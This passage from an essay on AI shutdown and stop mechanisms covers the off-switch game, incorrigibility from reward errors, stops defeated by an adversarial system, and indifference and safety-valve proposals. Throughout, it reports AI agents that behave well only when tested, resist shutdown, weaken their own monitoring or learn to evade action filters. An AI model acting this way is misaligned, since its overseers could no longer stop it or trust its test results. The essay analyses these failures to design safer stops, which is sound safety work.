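Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence and give a case where it is desirable. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. But a system that is confident and wrong would also stop an adult engineer from switching it off. Keeping the system permanently unsure of what people want is not a good solution, because a system that knows too little about this can't choose useful actions.

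The incentive can also disappear in other ways. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a system with another source of information might disable the switch, find out what the person wants, and only then decide. Neth adds that a system designed to be especially careful about worst cases may sometimes do better by its own standard if it avoids information. Designers might want such caution for other reasons.

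Programming errors are a more basic problem. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), one system in ten has a wrong sign in its reward function. In half of those cases, it ignores every instruction and causes a loss of 50, which costs

0.1 × 0.5 × 50 = 2.5

on average, while the most anyone can gain from the game is 2. Adding an off switch makes no difference if the faulty system can choose whether to obey it. Carey's objection is persuasive because a stop button exists for the day when everything else has gone wrong, and that includes the system's beliefs about what people want.

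### Two channels and one opponent

The earlier reliability calculation gave a two-channel stop circuit a probability of failure on demand of 2.4×10⁻⁴, including shared causes. Suppose that, when someone needs the stop, there is also a probability q that the system has a strategy that defeats both channels. The stop then fails with a probability of

q + (1 − q) × 2.4×10⁻⁴

| Probability of a strategy that defeats both channels | Probability that the stop fails | Roughly |
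|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00024 | 1 in 4,200 |
| 0.001 | 0.00124 | 1 in 800 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 | 1 | Every time |

Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities no longer gives the probability that both fail, because an opponent that needs both to fail will look for whatever they have in common. Adding a third channel doesn't help if the same strategy defeats it too.

This resembles a common-cause failure. Engineers can estimate those from years of records, but q depends on what the system can do and what it would gain, and both may change with the next model.

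A stop's average availability over time can also hide the danger. Suppose that on 1 day in 1,000 an agent does something its operator would want to stop, and that it disables both channels on half of those days. The stop is available on 99.95% of days, but it fails on half the days when people need it.

A learner can also find weaknesses by trial and error, without planning. A filter that misses 1 unsafe action in 1,000 looks good in a test on randomly chosen actions. But if unsafe actions earn more reward, a learner that tries 10,000 of them will get about ten past the filter and then repeat those. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment in which an agent learned to defeat a trained filter on its actions.

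### When the system can recognise a test

Langlois and Everitt also built a simulated world in which a supervisor tests the agent before letting it do a real job. The reward function has a flaw. In the real job, the agent gets a reward of 3 for exploiting the flaw and 2 for doing the job properly. If the agent exploits the flaw in the test, the supervisor cancels the real job and the agent gets −3.

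In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy learned to behave properly in the test and exploit the flaw in the real job. The algorithm had no concept of a supervisor or of deception. It kept whatever behaviour got the most reward, which included behaving well under observation.

The Q-learning agent tried to exploit the flaw in both places, so the supervisor stopped it every time. Langlois and Everitt consider this arguably the better result, although the agent earns less reward, because it shows the supervisor that the reward is wrong.

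If a system can tell a test from real use, even 2,995 successful tests, the number calculated for rockets, would show only how it behaves in tests. A company that plants a violation in a training run to measure how long the shutdown takes therefore has to keep the drill secret from the agent as well as from the staff on duty.

### Evidence from current systems

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports that some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in tests. Researchers dispute why. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* attributes one model's behaviour to unclear priorities and a misguided attempt to finish its task. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened their own monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*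 (2026).

Neither report establishes that a system wanted to survive, but a stop can fail without such a motive, just as a worker may bypass a door switch to save time. The remedy depends on the cause. Clearer instructions may be enough for a model that misunderstood its priorities, but they won't help if training has rewarded it for finishing the task regardless.

### Removing the reason to resist

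In factories, removing the reason to defeat a safeguard works better than fitting a stronger lock, and the planner's calculation suggests something similar for AI. Suppose that switching the system off only pauses the job, and that the job is still worth 95 units if someone resumes it later. Leaving the switch alone is then worth

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 95 = 99.5

which is more than the 99 from disabling it. Saving an agent's work before a stop could therefore make the stop safer as well as cheaper. But this helps only if people intend to resume the job. If the job itself is the problem, they will cancel it, and a system that predicts this has its old incentive back.

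*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) divides more general solutions into ignorance, uncertainty and indifference. Q-learning is an example of ignorance because it learns as if interruptions won't happen. The off-switch game is an example of uncertainty. Indifference means compensating the system for being stopped, so that a stop doesn't change its expected reward.

The compensation has to be exactly right. If the planner receives 100 units whether it finishes the job or someone switches it off, disabling the switch only wastes 1 unit. If it receives 150 for being switched off, it gains by provoking a shutdown. Even with the correct amount, a small side benefit can make disabling the switch worthwhile. Carey suggests that a system might find another use for the off switch's physical or computing resources. If that use were worth 2 units, the system would disable the switch, because it would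 end up with 101 units instead of 100.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses a stranger proposal, also explored by others, to make being shut down the system's main goal. The system would do useful work only while it can't reach the off switch. Conitzer imagines two sandboxes, one inside the other, with the switch between them. The developers make the outer one as strong as they can, but keep the inner one weak enough that a system with any ability they find worrying could also escape it and reach the switch. The switch then works like a safety valve on a boiler, which opens when the pressure gets too high. For example, if the developers worry about unrestricted internet access, they can arrange for a visit to a particular web page to shut the system down.

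Conitzer raises several objections to the idea. The system might shut itself down destructively, or first make large changes in the world to be sure of succeeding. It might spend its time looking for the switch instead of working. People might come to depend on a system that one day finds the switch and shuts itself down. Developers might respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and starting again, which would defeat the purpose.

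Conitzer's sketch of a safety proof shows how much would have to go right. For every dangerous set of abilities:

- A weaker set must be enough to get out of the inner sandbox.
- Developers must test a system between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
- That system must get out and press the switch immediately.
- The developers must then stop building stronger systems.

The second assumption rules out sudden jumps in ability. The third requires training to have produced the intended goal, which a programming error or a flawed reward would prevent. The last depends on people and may be the weakest, since a company that tolerates a bridged door switch to keep a press running might also restart a valuable AI system too soon. The proposal could still be useful alongside other safeguards, as Conitzer suggests, but it would be a poor replacement for them.

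### Where an independent cut-off still works

These failures don't affect every kind of stop. Suppose a neural network controls the welding robot from the first section, and a button and safety relay control two contactors in the robot's motor supply. The network can't learn or plan its way around that circuit if it has no connection to it. The ordinary reliability calculation still applies there, because the circuit's faults are still random.

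Carey's example supports this reply. If the designers hard-wire the faulty system to shut down on command, so that it can't choose to disobey, people can gain 0.9 on average from the game instead of losing. Carey therefore argues for systems whose shutdown depends on something like one small verified module rather than on a complete and correct account of human values. But people lose again if the system can avoid the situation in which the command works.

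If a machine can learn and plan, its cut-off has to be out of its reach. The machine must not be able to change the cut-off's software, send it false signals or persuade someone to disable it. A robot could also reach the button or its cables physically, so these belong outside the fence. Keeping the cut-off out of reach is feasible for one robot arm in one factory, but much harder for an AI agent running on rented servers in several countries.

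Even for the robot, the contactors cover only the later parts of a stop, after something has detected the danger and decided to act. If a person does this by watching for strange movements, a controller that behaves well while observed could keep that person from ever pressing the button. A light curtain is less vulnerable to this because it responds to a hand in the beam regardless of how the robot behaves.
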